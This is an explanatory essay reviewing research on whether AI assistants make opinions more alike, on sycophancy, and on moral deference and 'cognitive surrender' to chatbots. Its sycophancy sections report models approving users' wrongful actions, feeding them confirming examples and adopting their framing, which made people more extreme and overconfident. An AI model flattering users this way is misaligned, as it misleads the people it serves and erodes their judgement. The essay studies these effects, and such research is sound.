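Researchers gave GPT-3.5 questionnaires about values 1,000 times, using settings meant to make its answers vary. The answers still varied much less than those of people from different cultures, and they were closest to those of people in rich Western democracies. Users are therefore more likely to see a narrow range of views, though they may not adopt them.

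The claim about memory starts from the finding that people who recall an event together tend to reinforce the details they share and forget the ones nobody mentions. Sourati and colleagues think assistants could do this worldwide, because millions of people see the same suggestions. But the people in those groups had all experienced the same event, whereas each of the hundred job-holders brings different experiences to the conversation.

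Sourati and colleagues' concern about reasoning centres on *chain-of-thought prompting*, which means asking a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This often makes models more accurate, but it can backfire. In one test, GPT-4o had to learn to classify vehicles when most followed a simple rule and a few broke it. With step-by-step reasoning, it took four times as long to learn the correct labels because it kept applying the rule to the exceptions. Sourati and colleagues suggest that the popularity of this style may discourage more abstract or intuitive thinking, but the vehicle test measured how a model learns, not how people do.

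People can also explain a decision in steps without having reached it that way. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, then write a numbered list of signs for the doctor. If assistants taught every nurse to write such lists, their explanations would become more alike while their hunches stayed different. The hunches could still lose influence if colleagues began to dismiss any concern raised without a list.

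The claim about people who don't use AI has the least support. In an earlier version of the review, Sourati and colleagues argued that merely interacting with AI-written text could affect people, because people match one another's tone in conversation. The source they cited dates from 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. The idea is plausible because people do conform to those around them, but the strength of the pressure would depend on how much AI users had already converged. The published review lists the long-term effects of relying on AI for reasoning as an open question, because nobody has followed users for long enough.

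### Experiments with assistants that take a side

The best-known experiment on opinions predates ChatGPT's wide use. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in a mock online discussion about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an autocomplete tool, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that offered a continuation whenever they paused. For half of these writers, the researchers had secretly instructed the tool to argue that social media is good, and for the other half that it is bad.

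Writers with the favourable tool were about twice as likely as those without a tool to argue that social media is good, and the critical tool had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey of all the writers afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable tool said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without a tool.

The tools changed people's posts (about d = 0.5) much more than the opinions they reported in the survey (about d = 0.2). A researcher who inferred opinions from the posts would have greatly overestimated how far people had changed their minds.

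Few participants noticed the slant. Of those whose view the tool supported, 10% found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose view it contradicted. Laziness does not fully explain the results, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task wrote posts that leaned towards the tool's side.

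The team repeated the result with another topic, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). It then ran a larger study, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci with Jakesch, Mor Naaman and others. The study's two experiments involved 2,582 people, according to Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026).

In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some used an AI tool whose suggestions favoured the tests, and others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without the tool. On a five-point scale, the tool's users ended up nearly half a point more in favour of the tests than people who had no help. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not explain the shift. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who saw the suggestions but accepted none.

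In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those given a biased tool moved towards its position, and the control group did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those with AI help considered its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help.

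Warnings can make a chatbot less persuasive in conversation. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had portrayed it as politically biased. The warning may have worked because people can treat a chatbot's argument as someone else's, whereas autocomplete puts the argument into their own sentence. It also had a drawback, since it made ChatGPT less effective at correcting people's misconceptions.

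Williams-Ceci gave Dolan several possible explanations for the shift. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, or infer their opinions from it. The tool may also bring one side's arguments to mind more easily, in which case the arguments people think of would become more alike, along with their opinions. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

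They also measured only short-term effects. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* better tested what remains after the help ends. Participants made simulated medical diagnoses from images with biased AI advice, then did the same task alone and still made the AI's errors. In another study, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. When an AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and working with a biased AI made their own judgements more biased. People can therefore pick up the same mistake from an AI, but judging an image is quite different from holding a view on the death penalty.

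### Why a change of opinion is not necessarily convergence

Jakesch and colleagues used a strongly biased tool to learn what such tools could do. At first, they put a hidden instruction before each writer's text telling the model to argue for its assigned view, but the model's suggestions switched sides if the writer argued firmly for the opposite view. To prevent this, they had to insert a second one just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary autocomplete tool has no such instructions, so it may just help people say what they already think.

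Experiments with chatbots have a similar limitation. In one described in PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, the researchers secretly added instructions such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" to everything a participant typed. They also chose obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, on which few people already had firm views.

A change in average opinion also doesn't show whether opinions have become more alike. Suppose two people start at 2 and 4 on a five-point scale. If an assistant moves both up by half a point, they end at 2.5 and 4.5, still two points apart. If it moves each of them a quarter of the way towards 5, they end at 2.75 and 4.25, only 1.5 points apart. Opinions converge only if people far from the assistant's position move further than people close to it. In Jakesch's experiment, the two tools shifted their users' opinions in opposite directions,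 so the two groups moved apart.

Critics can reply that the main commercial assistants may all push in the same direction. In the largest study of perceived slant, Americans judged nearly all the models to lean towards Democratic views. If they are right, switching between assistants would do little to cancel the effect. But an ordinary assistant's lean is probably much weaker than one that researchers maintain with hidden instructions, and it may disappear when a user clearly wants something else.

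A few studies measured agreement or spread more directly. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), the share of people who took the same side as the AI rose after they read its answer, by 16.7 percentage points on fact-checking questions and 15.2 points on questions of opinion. On the factual questions, people also became more certain, whichever side they took. If the AI was right, this convergence could be the kind that defenders want.

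*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) measured the distance between the two most extreme opinions in each group before and after the group discussed policies such as facial recognition. Discussion narrowed this distance in every condition, most of all among people who had prepared with an AI that guided their reflection. Average opinions moved in the same direction whether or not people had used the AI, so the AI did not obviously pull them towards one side. The researchers acknowledge that changes during the preparation could reflect careful thought or unwanted steering.

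In another experiment, people discussed controversial subjects in small groups while an AI suggested messages they could use, edit or ignore. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) found no association between how much individuals used the AI and changes in the diversity of their opinions. The two studies used AI for different purposes, which may explain their different results. In both, people also talked to one another, unlike someone who is alone when asking an assistant for advice.

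### Assistants that agree with everyone

An assistant could also make people's opinions less alike by agreeing with each person. Researchers call this agreement *sycophancy*, but they use the term for different things. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that some studies measure agreement with false claims, while others measure approval of a user's actions, support for a user's politics, or failure to question how a user has framed a problem. The last is the hardest to notice, because an assistant can answer a slanted question accurately without pointing out the slant.

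Preference tuning can encourage sycophancy if raters like agreement, and users seem to like it. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), 1,000 people used assistants with different personalities and opinions. They preferred the ones that shared their opinions and considered them more trustworthy, competent and persuasive. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations has more information about what each person wants to hear.

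Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people recount a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases, on average. The models were all from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

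The team also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. People who spoke to the approving version later rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who spoke to the disapproving one. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. Because neither version was neutral, the experiment can't separate the effect of agreement from that of disagreement.

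Participants in both groups described their chatbot as objective or fair about equally often. Some of those who had received only approval praised it as "free from bias". The approval affected people even without a warm tone. In a related experiment, the researchers kept the content the same but made the delivery more neutral, and Cinoo Lee told Fortune (2026) that "it made no difference".

For *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments in which a total of 3,285 people discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with chatbots. The researchers told some chatbots to agree with participants and others to challenge them. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, reports that the agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and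 more certain, while the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People tended to see the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

The third experiment tested one-sided facts and validation separately. The facts did most to make people's views more extreme, whereas the validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Removing validation would therefore do little to stop an assistant from pushing people apart if it still selected facts that suited their views. However, these chatbots, like the autocomplete tools, were following instructions that ordinary assistants don't have.

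*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how selected facts can mislead even a careful thinker. An honest source gives examples that reflect how the world is, while a sycophantic one gives examples that would be likely if the user's guess were correct. A person who mistakes sycophantic examples for honest ones becomes more confident without getting any closer to the truth.

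The researchers tested this by asking people to discover a hidden rule about numbers, which was that they were even. Someone who guesses "numbers that rise by two" and receives 8, 10 and 12 will think the guess is right, but 4, 90 and 36 would show that it was too narrow. Among people who received random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, nearly five times the rate among people whose examples came from a GPT model in its default state, with no instruction to be agreeable.

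*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users. A language model played five political characters, from a right-wing populist to a left-wing activist, and discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT and Grok. The researchers found that the chatbots adopted their partners' framing. But the characters were instructed to keep trying to win the chatbot over until they succeeded or judged it hopeless, which few real users do. The simulation also can't show whether chatbots change users' opinions, since the characters have none.

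### When both sides get a confident answer

Suppose a town is considering closing its high street to cars. A café owner is 60% sure this would help local trade, and a hardware shop owner is 60% sure it would hurt it. Research on similar towns is evenly divided.

The café owner asks an assistant why closing the street would be good for shops. The reply cites findings that more people walk past, stay longer, and spend more at outdoor tables. It adds that shops selling bulky goods can lose customers, but concludes that the evidence, on balance, supports closing the street. The hardware man asks why closing it would be bad for shops. He gets three findings about lost deliveries, parking and sales, an acknowledgement that cafés often gain, and the opposite conclusion. Both replies are calm and mention the other side, and every finding in them may be true.

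Suppose each owner considers a finding twice as likely to appear if it supports the correct side. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives:

odds after = odds before × 2^(findings in favour − findings against)

Before they asked, the café owner put the chance that closure would help trade at 60% and the hardware man put it at 40%, so each was 60% sure of their own view, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Each then received three findings in favour of that view and one against, which multiplied the odds by four, to 6 to 1, or 86%. The café owner now puts the chance that closure would help trade at 86%, and the hardware man puts it at 14%. If both had received three findings on each side, neither would have changed their estimate.

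An embedding model might still score the two replies as very similar, so a study of the text could report convergence while the owners' opinions moved apart. The owners might also start to argue in the same way, if both learnt to present three findings and a concession.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* presents an economic model of an AI whose objectives are to be accurate and to please the user. In the model, users who understand this can correct for the predictable bias, but they still learn less because the AI's messages depend less on the facts. Users who underestimate the bias treat the AI's agreement as evidence, so their political preferences distort their beliefs about the facts.

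Asking the opposite question would reveal the problem more directly, but someone who has just received a balanced-sounding answer has little reason to ask it. Fortune (2025) reported a suggestion for developers from Cen, a researcher on an MIT study of how chatbots answered election questions. Cen thought it could be better for chatbots to start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation develop from there. That would reduce the divergence, but critics of uniformity worry about everyone getting the same first answer.

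### What a population-level test would need

These experiments don't show whether assistants' shared leanings or their tendency to agree with each user has more influence on a whole population. A test would have to use ordinary assistants, with no hidden instruction to take a side or to flatter. Since so many people already use an assistant, researchers might pay a random half of a large sample of users to stop for six months. They could also switch off the memory feature for some of those who continued, to learn how much personalisation matters.

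Researchers would need to measure people's opinions, without AI present, before and after they use an assistant, on subjects with and without familiar political sides. They would need to measure the spread of opinion within each political camp as well as the average and the overall spread, because members of each camp could become more alike while the camps moved further apart. They would also have to ask people for their reasons, count how many different ones each group gave, and set tasks that people can solve in several ways. With participants' permission, they could save the conversations and check whether people with opposite views had received the same answer or opposite ones.

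If opinions follow a bell curve, such a study would need about 3,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% fall in the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. With groups of about 500, like those in Jakesch's experiment, the fall would have to be about 12% for the same chance of detection.

Randomising individuals would also miss any indirect pressure on people who don't use AI, because both groups would hear the same colleagues and neighbours. To detect that pressure, researchers would have to randomise whole workplaces or towns, which would require many more participants. They could then compare people who had never used an assistant in places with many users to similar people in places with few.

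## When personal questions receive impersonal answers

Critics would still have a complaint even if assistants made nobody's opinions more alike. They fear that people will stop working out answers that depend on who they are, and will accept impersonal ones that sound like facts. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some questions have no correct answer apart from the standpoint of the person asking.
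2. Assistants answer these questions in the same voice as factual ones.
3. People therefore treat the answer as a finding.
4. Adopting the answer replaces the work by which a person forms a standpoint.
5. That work has value of its own.

The argument takes its premises from different writers. Ramsoomair (2025), in *Pressing Matters*, argues that the models' tone helps make partial information look neutral. Jacobin's *Movements Need the Critical Thinking That AI Destroys* warns of "the quiet outsourcing of judgment itself". Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, defends the value of making up one's own mind, though without discussing AI. Four questions help test the argument: how much of a medicine to take, what one's favourite dish is, whether to forgive a friend, and what career to choose.

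### Whether the answer depends on who is asking

The usual adult limit for paracetamol is eight 500-milligram tablets in 24 hours, and the boat restorer's opinion doesn't change that. The right limit for him may depend on his weight and the state of his liver, but those are facts a doctor can measure, not part of his standpoint. An answer can therefore differ from person to person without being subjective, so the argument's first premise is false for the drug dose. Whether to have a treatment at all, however, can depend on the patient's standpoint. Knutzen lists chemotherapy among the decisions that people may be wrong to leave to someone else. An oncologist can calculate the dose and estimate how much time it might add, but the patient has to decide what that time is worth to her.

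Nobody can correct the boat restorer if he says his favourite dish is fish pie, but he could be wrong about what he would enjoy at a new restaurant. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul gives the example of durian, a strong-smelling tropical fruit. Someone who has never eaten it can't know what it tastes like to him. An assistant with data on what people with similar tastes enjoyed might predict his reaction better than he could, but only his reaction would show whether the prediction was right.

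Deciding whether to forgive someone involves several kinds of question. Suppose the woman with the bullying manager has a friend who saw the bullying and said nothing when the company asked. The woman might ask whether her friend was afraid of losing her own job, which is a factual question, and whether that fear excuses her silence, which is a moral one. Many philosophers think moral questions have correct answers.

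Critics can accept this. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a phone app that people know to be reliable on moral questions, and still finds something wrong with simply believing what it says. Knutzen similarly thinks that you should normally decide for yourself whether to marry your partner, even though an outsider might judge better. The argument can therefore hold without its first premise, provided that the work of deciding has value even when somebody else already knows the answer.

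A career raises a further problem because it can change the person who chooses it. Paul argues that some choices give people knowledge they could not have had beforehand and also change what they care about. The usual way to decide is to estimate how much one would value each outcome, but a career may change those values.

Suppose the 24-year-old rates her present job at 6 out of 10 and life at the risky new company at 4, because she likes free evenings. After five years there, she would care more about the work and rate that life at 8. If she stayed, her values would not change. Let w be the weight she gives to her later values, between 0 and 1. Leaving is then worth:

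4 × (1 − w) + 8 × w = 4 + 4w

Leaving scores higher than staying, which scores 6, only if w is more than a half. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends a weighting of this kind in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). An assistant can do the sum, and might estimate the 8 from other people's accounts, but no fact about start-ups or salaries determines what w should be for her.

Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa replied to Paul in 2015 that people can learn a lot about an unfamiliar life from those who have lived it. This favours assistants, which can draw on far more accounts than anyone could collect from friends. Paul objects to relying on such evidence alone, because a person who chose only by what happened to others would leave her perspective out of her own life. She suggests that people instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they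 would become in it.

### One voice for facts and personal questions

In *When Everything Sounds Too Smooth*, Burzlaff (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a scholarly article about how institutions should communicate with bereaved people. The article's author had hedged her claims and kept returning to questions she couldn't answer. The summary had five sections and a confident thesis, and left out her hesitation. This is one reader's experience of one summary, but Burzlaff had the original and could see what was missing, whereas the woman who asks whether to forgive her friend has nothing to compare the answer with.

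Ramsoomair quotes a journalist's description of the models' usual manner as "bland, conformist, Wikipedia-esque". She thinks this tone adds to the impression of neutrality that information already gives when a search separates it from its context. Her point is about information in general, but it may matter more for personal advice, which often mixes facts with opinions. A reply to the 24-year-old might say that her notice period is four weeks, that many young companies fail, and that it makes sense to put stability first. She can check the first two statements, but the third is a view about how to live, and the reply doesn't mark it as different.

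A level tone does no harm in an answer about paracetamol, where false hesitation could be dangerous. On other questions, an assistant can avoid it. In the Model Spec's example about comparing job offers, the model states which of the person's priorities it has assumed. The second premise therefore applies only to some answers. It would not apply to the reply to the 24-year-old if that reply had said "I've put stability first; would you?"

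### Whether people treat the answer as a finding

People can act on advice without believing it. Howell says he might always wear the shirt his wife recommends without forming a view on whether it looks best. He calls this *active deference*, and contrasts it with *doxastic deference*, in which a person adopts the belief as well. The boat restorer may order monkfish because an assistant suggested it, but he is unlikely to call it his favourite dish before tasting it. If he dislikes it, he will know within minutes and will have spoiled only one dinner.

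A career choice takes much longer to test, and the person never lives the alternative. If the nurse stays until her pension and feels restless, she won't learn how she would have felt if she had left. Her restlessness may not seem to count against the advice, because the advice included a warning that change is hard.

The evidence on whether people treat such advice as a finding is mixed. Castelo and colleagues' experiments count against it, because people trusted algorithms less on tasks they considered subjective. The study by Cheng and colleagues supports it for quarrels, because some people called a chatbot unbiased when it had only taken their side.

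What people take on trust also matters. Howell distinguishes three kinds of moral deference, which fit the nurse's decision quite well. If she asks how much pension she would lose, she relies on the assistant for facts, which Howell calls *empirical* deference. If she says that time with her grandchildren matters more to her than money and asks which option suits that, her deference is *derivative*, because the answer rests on her own values. If she asks what ought to matter to her at 58 and adopts the reply, it is *foundational*. Howell finds empirical deference unproblematic, derivative deference somewhat troubling and foundational deference the most troubling.

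A short question can make these kinds hard to tell apart. Suppose the nurse types only "Should I leave my job?" and the assistant puts financial security first, though she never mentioned it. She may assume that the answer follows from her own values, and so accept the assistant's priority without noticing.

### Whether advice replaces a person's own thinking

Assistants seldom give a verdict without giving reasons. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) distinguishes advice from *pure moral testimony*, a moral judgement offered without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals". She thinks it is fine to take moral advice if one critically assesses it. An assistant that tells the woman to forgive her friend will probably explain why, and she may see at once that one of its reasons is wrong, in which case the answer has made her think.

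But someone who can give reasons may still be deferring. Knutzen imagines Tammy, who relies on her thoughtful friend Sam to tell her whether eating meat is permissible. If challenged, Tammy can find reasons for her view, but they aren't what convinced her. An assistant makes it easier to end up in Tammy's position because it provides reasons along with the verdict. The woman deciding whether to forgive her friend might repeat three good reasons for doing so, though she would have accepted the opposite conclusion just as readily with three others. She could check by asking herself whether she would change her mind if one of the reasons turned out to be false.

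Knutzen argues that people should worry less about how they first form a moral belief than about what sustains it. If you tell me about the mating habits of arctic foxes in Kamchatka, I can reasonably rely on your word for the next 20 years. But something has gone wrong if, after 20 years, your word is still my only reason for believing that it would be wrong to hunt the foxes to extinction. On this view, the woman can take an assistant's advice tonight without giving up the work of forming a standpoint, as long as she goes on to think about it. This is harder with a career decision, because if the nurse resigns and later changes her mind, she might not get her job back.

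One objection is that nobody forms a standpoint alone. People get their views from parents, friends, novels and priests, and often find out what they think by talking. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou accept this in *The Intercepted Self* and base their concerns about AI on it. They defend a *relational* view of the self, in which a person has no fixed core of preferences and keeps developing through dealings with other people, language and tools. They recall Plato's story of King Thamus, who feared that writing would weaken people's memories. Few people now see writing as a threat, and knowledge as we understand it depends on writing.

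Schiller and colleagues are most concerned about assistants that act before a person has formed a wish, such as an AI that decides what you would like best at a new restaurant. Designers want such systems to act as their users would expect. But preferences both shape behaviour and are shaped by it, so an assistant that predicts accurately could help to keep someone as he is. Schiller and colleagues call the result the "essentialist self 2.0", a person whose past choices have become a fixed description of him. If an assistant ordered fish pie for the boat restorer every Friday, he might not discover that he no longer liked it.

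The favourite dish therefore supports the critics' case slightly more than it first appears to. One recommendation does no harm, but years of accurate ones could leave him with less experience of finding out what he likes. Regular customers who always order the same dish also miss that experience without any technology, and an assistant could just as easily suggest something new. Schiller and colleagues also describe the opposite danger, that systems could learn to exploit changes in people's desires to keep them engaged. They present both dangers as possibilities for future systems and measure neither.

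They also ask whether a person's actions remain her own. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two addicts who take the same drug from the same compulsion. One endorses the craving, and the other wishes he didn't have it. Frankfurt held that only the first fully owns what he does. By this test, the nurse can own a plan that an assistant drew up for her if she considers it and wants to be guided by it. She has a weaker claim to it if she merely lets it happen. Schiller and colleagues wonder whether people in that position would blame the machine when things went wrong.

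Assistants can also help people form a standpoint. Suppose the woman writes that she is "not even angry, just tired of her". An assistant could ask whether she wants an apology or wants the friendship to end. It could offer three readings of the friend's silence: fear, disloyalty or a misunderstanding about what the company was asking. If she dismisses two of them with irritation, she has learnt something about her own view. The assistant could then put that view into words, and she could reply that the wording is nearly right but too harsh. The assistant still influences her by choosing the questions, as a good friend would, but she has to do the judging. People who use an assistant this way are a counterexample to the fourth premise, which holds only when the answer replaces such an exchange.

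### Why thinking it through might matter

Hills argues that people who take a moral judgement on trust may know that something is right without understanding why. In her view, understanding consists of abilities. If the woman understands why she should forgive her friend, she can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can reach the conclusion from the reasons, and supply the reasons when she hears the conclusion. She can also do both in a similar case, for example if a cousin keeps quiet to protect a child. People develop these abilities by practising, much as they learn to ride a bicycle, so hearing a correct answer doesn't provide them.

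Howell doubts that understanding is all that matters. He imagines Urkel, who knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral reactions and has to look up whether causing needless pain is bad. He also imagines Ursula, who explains herself poorly but reliably does the right thing and has fitting feelings about it. Howell finds something admirable in Ursula that Urkel lacks. He concludes that beliefs taken on trust tend to be cut off from the feelings, motives and habits that make up a person's character.

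His account suits forgiveness particularly well. Forgiving someone usually involves letting go of resentment, which the woman can't do just by accepting a claim. An assistant might convince her that she ought to forgive, and she might write a gracious message but stay as angry as before. Hills replies that trusting someone else's judgement could be a first step, and that the feelings could follow. That seems possible here too. After sending the message, she might meet her friend for coffee and find that her anger had gone.

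Other philosophers defend moral deference more strongly. Karen Jones describes Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, and argues that he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist. David Enoch admits that nationalist feeling sways him when his country, Israel, goes to war, and that he regrets it weeks later. His colleague Alon judges clearly from the beginning. Enoch argues that he should trust Alon's judgement at such times, because refusing would needlessly risk doing wrong. A woman who knows that she holds grudges could give the same reason for listening to an adviser who doesn't.

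Sliwa thinks other facts explain why moral deference seems odd. According to Hills, Sliwa points out that the examples often feature people who are ignorant of something basic, ask about a matter on which no reliable adviser exists, or want to avoid responsibility. Without those features, she sees nothing wrong with relying on a trustworthy person. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, also argues that Hills's list of abilities can't explain why first-hand experience matters to moral understanding. This is a problem for assistants, which can pass on what people have written about being betrayed but can't give the woman the experience. In reply to Hills, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives knowledge without understanding. Relying on testimony may be less than ideal, but people wouldn't necessarily understand more if they ignored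 it.

Knutzen takes a middle position that fits the four cases best. He defends a presumption against moral deference that people can set aside when a decision is urgent, the stakes are high and somebody else is better placed to judge. One of his reasons is that we expect people to justify themselves to one another. The boat restorer can justify how many tablets he took by citing the limit on the leaflet, and nobody will expect a further reason. "The waiter recommended it" is a good reason for ordering monkfish. But if the friend asks why she has been forgiven and the woman says that ChatGPT advised it, the friend will probably feel that she hasn't quite been forgiven.

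The nurse owes fewer people an explanation for her choice of career, but she may need one herself. On a bad day in her new job, knowing that the assistant called her choice sensible won't help her much in deciding whether to stay. Knutzen offers only a hypothesis that his account extends beyond morality to questions such as marriage and the meaning of life, but two of his reasons do hold for personal choices. People who reason through one hard choice may do better at the next, and those who understand the reasons for a rule can tell when it doesn't apply to them.

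He doesn't think this work outweighs everything else, since a person's time may be better used elsewhere and some people judge badly. But he compares moral agency with bringing up children. You aren't obliged to give your children to another couple because they would be slightly better parents. Similarly, an assistant's slightly better record on careers would not settle whether the nurse should let it choose hers. If its record were far better and a mistake would ruin her, the comparison would favour letting the assistant choose.

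### An adviser that millions share

When a person gives advice, the listener can take that person's life into account. If the nurse's sister tells her to stay, the nurse may remember that her sister once lost her savings in a failed café, and discount the advice a little. Schiller and colleagues argue that an AI assistant, unlike a human one, has no position of its own and exists only in relation to its user's position. Developers' choices give it leanings, but it has no personal history that the nurse could consider. An assistant could partly make up for this by stating its priorities, as a cautious adviser might.

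Schiller and colleagues also think that being seen by another person, and sometimes being ashamed, helps people understand themselves. A friend who says "you're being unfair to her" risks an argument, and the woman knows it, whereas an assistant risks nothing. Many users value this, and research that Schiller and colleagues cite finds that people like that companion chatbots are always available and don't judge them. Someone might admit to a chatbot that she envied her friend, and think more honestly as a result, but she might not see how another person reacts to the admission.

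People also shared advisers before AI. Benjamin Spock's guide to baby care, first published in 1946, sold tens of millions of copies. Editions from the 1950s onwards advised parents to lay babies on their fronts, a position that researchers later linked to cot death. Knutzen's general concern is that errors spread quickly in a population that defers heavily, while people who think separately provide a check. Spock's advice was at least in print, where any doctor could read it and object. An assistant gives its advice in private conversations, in slightly different words each time, so a shared slant may be harder to notice.

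Ramsoomair is concerned with the people whose experience a shared adviser is least likely to reflect. She takes the term *epistemic friction* from the philosopher José Medina, who uses it for the productive tension that arises when people with different experiences try to make sense to one another. According to standpoint theory, a tradition in feminist philosophy, people at the margins of a society can often see what its usual accounts leave out, because they have to live with both those accounts and their own experience. Ramsoomair notes that this advantage isn't automatic and doesn't guarantee that they are right.

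Sometimes no word exists yet for what a person has experienced. The philosopher Miranda Fricker gives the example of sexual harassment, which American women named in the mid-1970s after meeting to compare what had happened to them at work. Ramsoomair argues that AI struggles to notice such gaps because it learns from what people have already written. An assistant trained on the books and newspapers of 1974 might have given each woman tactful advice on handling a flirtatious boss. Each might then have had a reasonable plan and never attended the meeting. But an assistant today can tell a woman who has never heard the term that her experience has a name and that the law may protect her.

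Ramsoomair considers the objection that the flat voice is a temporary fault, since mistranslations can expose gaps in the data and developers can train models on examples with more context. She describes Michael Bommer, who was dying of cancer and recorded 300 sentences and 150 stories so that an AI version of him could talk to his family. If a model can learn one man's voice, it might learn the voices that are now missing. She replies that people would still have fewer unmediated conversations, and that when a misunderstanding occurs, an AI system produces more text instead of investigating it.

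She supports this reply with argument and examples, not measurements, and it is too sweeping for assistants that ask what their users mean. But she identifies a problem that better imitation would not solve. Suppose one assistant wrote the woman's message to her friend and another wrote the friend's answer, each convincingly imitating its user's voice. The friends might make up without learning that they remembered the company's questions quite differently.

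## How reliance on AI can reduce a person's agency

A person who has an assistant write her message may be giving up a decision or only saving herself an hour. The woman with the bullying manager, for example, wants to complain but first has to put two years of emails in order. If an assistant does that for her, she has delegated a task and gained agency.

If she instead asks whether the manager's behaviour justifies a complaint, and takes the assistant's word for it, she has deferred to it on a judgement. If years of this leave her unable to tell bullying from fair criticism, she has lost a skill. If her company replaces most of its staff with AI, it will have less reason to care whether the remaining employees complain, and she will have lost influence over an institution even if her own judgement is good. Any of these losses can happen without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

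### Whether people check an AI's answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person gets help from a tool but keeps reasoning, as an accountant does with a calculator.

In the first experiment, 359 people at a university laboratory answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A random third of the participants worked alone. The others could consult a GPT-4o chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a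 short explanation each time.

People working alone got 45.8% of the answers right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it had the correct answer and 31.5% right when it had the wrong one. The last two figures include the questions on which people never opened the chat, nearly half of the total. When they did open it, they gave the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was correct and 79.8% if it was wrong.

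The 79.8% overstates how often people surrendered, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the one that people tend to reach unaided. Someone who had already thought "10 cents" before seeing the chatbot agree would count as having followed it. The fall in accuracy is a better measure, since the wrong answers were assigned at random. Accuracy fell by 14.3 points across all these questions. If the chatbot had no effect on people who didn't open it, accuracy fell by about 27 points among those who did. So in roughly a quarter of these consultations, the wrong answer led someone to miss a question they would otherwise have got right. Some of these people may have read the explanation carefully and been wrongly convinced by it, rather than deferring to the chatbot.

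The same figures partly support the case for AI assistants. Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 points when the chatbot was right and lowered accuracy by 14.3 points when it was wrong, so access would have helped on average if the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better judge can be the best choice.

The effect on confidence is harder to defend. People with the chatbot averaged 77.0% confidence in their answers, compared with 65.3% for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. People who feel surer each time they consult a chatbot have little reason to check its next answer.

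In a later experiment, the researchers offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among those who got neither payment nor feedback. They still followed most of the wrong answers. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, it's unclear which helped. Outside a laboratory, people seldom get either payment or immediate feedback.

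People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, which suggests that some of them were deferring to the AI. In the first experiment, people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the wrong answers. These are correlations, since the researchers couldn't assign trust or intelligence at random.

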